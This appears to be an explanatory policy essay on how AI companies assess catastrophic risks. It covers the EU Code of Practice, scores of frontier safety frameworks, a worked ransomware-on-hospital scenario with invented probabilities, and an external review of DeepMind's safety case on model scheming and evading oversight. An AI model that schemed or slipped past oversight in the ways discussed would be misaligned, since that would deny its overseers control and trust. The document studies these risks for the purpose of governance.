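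The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

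A company that signs the Code starts by identifying risks. It must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, help with large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of many people or of powerful people. It must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, using sources such as past incidents.

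Next, it writes scenarios in which each risk becomes a real harm and develops them into risk models, which trace the steps between the AI model and the harm. The Code's glossary notes that people often call this threat modelling, but avoids the term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Khlaaf complained about this same confusion.

The company then evaluates the model, although the Code lists evaluation before risk modelling. The two steps can overlap and repeat, but the scenarios come before both. Testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the attackers in the scenario, so the company has to decide who those attackers are before designing the test. It also has to do some open-ended testing, which may reveal behaviour that no scenario covered.

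From all this, the company estimates how likely and severe the harm is, for instance in a matrix like the one for Codex. It compares the result with risk tiers that it has defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin, because tests may not reveal everything a model can do and users may defeat the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the analysis.

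### From a cyberattack back to a measurement

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help criminals attack a hospital. The worst outcome is that the hospital's computers go down, ambulances have to drive to another city, and a patient dies on the way. The attackers are a small gang that wants a ransom. They are good at tricking employees but have little technical skill.

In very general terms, the gang has to get into the hospital's network, reach the systems that matter, and shut them down. Imagine that its chances at these stages, each assuming success at the one before, are 80%, 10% and 50%. The chance that the whole attack works is

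0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04

If 50 such gangs try each year, about two succeed.

If the model makes the first stage certain, perhaps by writing flawless emails to employees, the total rises only from 4% to 5%. If it instead raises the gang's chance at the second stage from 10% to 60%, the total becomes 24%, and 12 hospitals a year go down instead of two. More gangs may also try once attacks are more likely to work. The company therefore needs to measure the model's effect on the second stage, because a test of how well it writes deceptive emails could produce an alarming score but be of little use in assessing this scenario.

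The company can also use the scenario to set the threshold. If it will accept at most a doubling of the total, to 8%, the gang's chance of success at the second stage can be no higher than 20%, since 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08. But this assumes that the model doesn't help with the other stages. If the model raised the chance of success to 100% at the first stage and 80% at the third, the total would reach 8% without any improvement at the second. The company therefore has to measure all three stages before it can rely on a limit for one.

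To measure the second stage, the company could recruit people about as skilled as the gang and give half of them the model and the other half ordinary tools. Everyone would attack a practice network with no connection to the internet. The company might set its limit at 15% to leave a safety margin. Twenty people with the model would be too few, because if three of them succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 38%.

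A model might also carry out the whole attack by itself, and then the gang's skills would hardly matter. Under an older template for company frameworks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the risk is unacceptable if a model can carry out sufficiently sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously and there aren't adequate safeguards. The company would need to test this separately, with the model working alone.

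These percentages are invented, and a real company would have trouble estimating them. But it could ask its security staff where unskilled gangs usually fail, and the answer would be enough to decide which stage to test first.

### How far companies go

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks describing how they would manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve that had appeared. Six other companies, including Mistral AI, had made the promise but had not published a framework.

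Researchers at the organisation SaferAI took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% to 100%, and gave firm commitments more credit than phrases like "we may consider". One or two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Risk identification, which covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and risk modelling, made up a quarter of the total score.

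| Company | Overall | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

Meta scored 41% for risk modelling alone, xAI scored 31%, and the others scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. No company published estimates of how probable or severe its scenarios were, so outsiders can't tell why the companies chose them or which they consider most urgent.

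The companies scored lowest, between 0% and 10%, on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. Most frameworks cover two to four familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and don't explain why others are missing. Cohere is an exception. It says it leaves out the danger of models acting or copying themselves autonomously because studies of it are still methodologically weak.

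These scores measure what each company has promised in one document, and a company may do more or less than that. For example, xAI came second for risk modelling, but it released its model Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. An earlier draft of the framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills.

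The criteria are also deliberately ambitious, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But companies could raise their low scores by adopting practices that others already use. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would get 47% for risk identification, while the median was 16%.

Some of the frameworks have changed since they were scored. Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its policy. The company published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and replaced the policy in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that revisions to frameworks had made several commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear explanation.

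### Why an outsider should trace the routes again

Even a company that publishes a detailed safety argument can leave out a route to harm. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It argued that a model would need to be able to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could and to understand its own situation. The company's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both abilities.

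*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined DeepMind's argument for about a day a week over three months. Besides checking the reasoning line by line, they made their own list of ways a model used inside Google could lead to severe harm, then compared it with the company's argument.

The reviewers found that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm, even without scheming. Employees might rely on a model too much and become less careful in their own checks, and a later mistake could then reach systems that millions of people use.

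They also questioned the claim that only exceptional stealth could get past normal oversight, and gave two examples in which one bad change passed the usual controls without being hidden. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

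The second example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because they set the financial threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. DeepMind could also fairly reply that its safety case was only meant to cover scheming, not accidents. But if one careless change can do this much damage, a scheming model may not need exceptional stealth to do the same, so the examples also weaken the argument about scheming. And a manager could easily misremember the safety case as showing that the model can't cause severe harm by any means.

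DeepMind's researchers set out to show that the model couldn't scheme, so they asked what a model would need in order to scheme. The reviewers started from the harm and asked what could lead to it. A reviewer who only checks the steps of a company's argument will probably miss anything the company left out at the start.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and worked mostly from public documents, so the company may have an analysis of accidents that it hasn't published. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release or had written it purely as research. They praised the company for making its argument so explicit and publishing its tests, since the review would have been nearly impossible otherwise.

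### Assessment before training

The Code requires companies to carry out the full assessment at least before they put a model on the market. By then the company has trained the model, and its own staff may have been using it for months. All the routes that the DeepMind reviewers traced concerned such internal use.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends assessments before training as well. It cites a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before release and 94% that they should also do so before training. The respondents work on such questions, so they may be keener on assessments than other people.

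Some decisions are much easier at this stage. A company can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as EvolutionaryScale did with data on viruses, which is easier than removing the knowledge from a finished model. It can secure its computers before they hold anything worth stealing. It can also set its thresholds before it knows the results and before it has spent heavily on a model it might have to shelve.

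Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. A company about to train a much larger model knows even less about its abilities than OpenAI's team knew about Codex before testing it. An assessment before training can use a forecast of those abilities, but it can't replace the later assessment. Koessler and Schuett describe the fishbone method, in which people start from a harm and repeatedly ask how it might occur. A company could do this for the attack on the hospital before training begins, and decide what it would do if the model turned out to be good at the second stage.

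The Code partly does this. Companies have to run lighter tests at points they choose during development, for example each time training has used a certain amount of computing power. They also have to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their current ones.

### Paperwork, small firms and self-chosen scenarios

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes of 2026 were mostly cosmetic and only delayed the problem. Parliament and Council admit that complying has been more burdensome than expected. There is also a risk that companies will fill in risk assessments as a formality, as many data scientists do with ethics checklists.

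A form is harder to fill in thoughtlessly if it requires a numerical limit that can be tested. The maker of the recruitment software could write "We have considered the risk of unfair rejection" without committing to anything, but it might have to stop a launch if a test showed that the software exceeded the limit of five percentage points. The limit is only useful if somebody checks that it is sensible, though, and Article 9 lets providers choose their own.

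The cost to small firms is a more serious problem for Article 9 than for the Code. Few small companies train models with systemic risk, and those that do may give less detail in their reports. But a start-up with six employees could easily write software that sorts job applications. The law of July 2026 lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form of quality management that only the very smallest could use before. The law doesn't exempt them from Article 9, and an exemption would be hard to justify to an applicant whom a start-up's software had wrongly rejected.

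Companies can also choose scenarios that their models will pass. The Code requires "appropriate" scenarios but leaves their number and detail to the company, which also defines its own risk tiers. The four compulsory risks set a minimum, and companies must send their reports to the Commission's AI Office and give outside evaluators access to their models. These requirements help, but an official who reads a well-written scenario about one kind of cyberattack may not notice that a more likely one is missing. It would be safer to have outsiders write some of the scenarios.

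Fining companies for violating their frameworks may make the frameworks vaguer, because companies can reduce their risk of fines by promising less. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Such a law therefore needs to set a minimum for what the framework contains.

In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing at the leading AI companies, and for a government power to block risky training, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Officials could hardly use that power unless companies assessed the risks before training began. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", accusing the industry of shaping regulation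 to serve itself.

The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic had the highest overall score in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, so rules modelled on its practice would probably cost it less than they would cost its rivals. Large companies can also afford the fixed cost of an assessment more easily than a newcomer that has just reached the frontier. But a rule that suits Anthropic can still prevent harm, and the rivals with the lowest scores also have an interest in the outcome. The risk of regulatory capture would be smaller if people outside the industry wrote the required scenarios and set the thresholds, and if the rules covered only models that could cause the harms in question.
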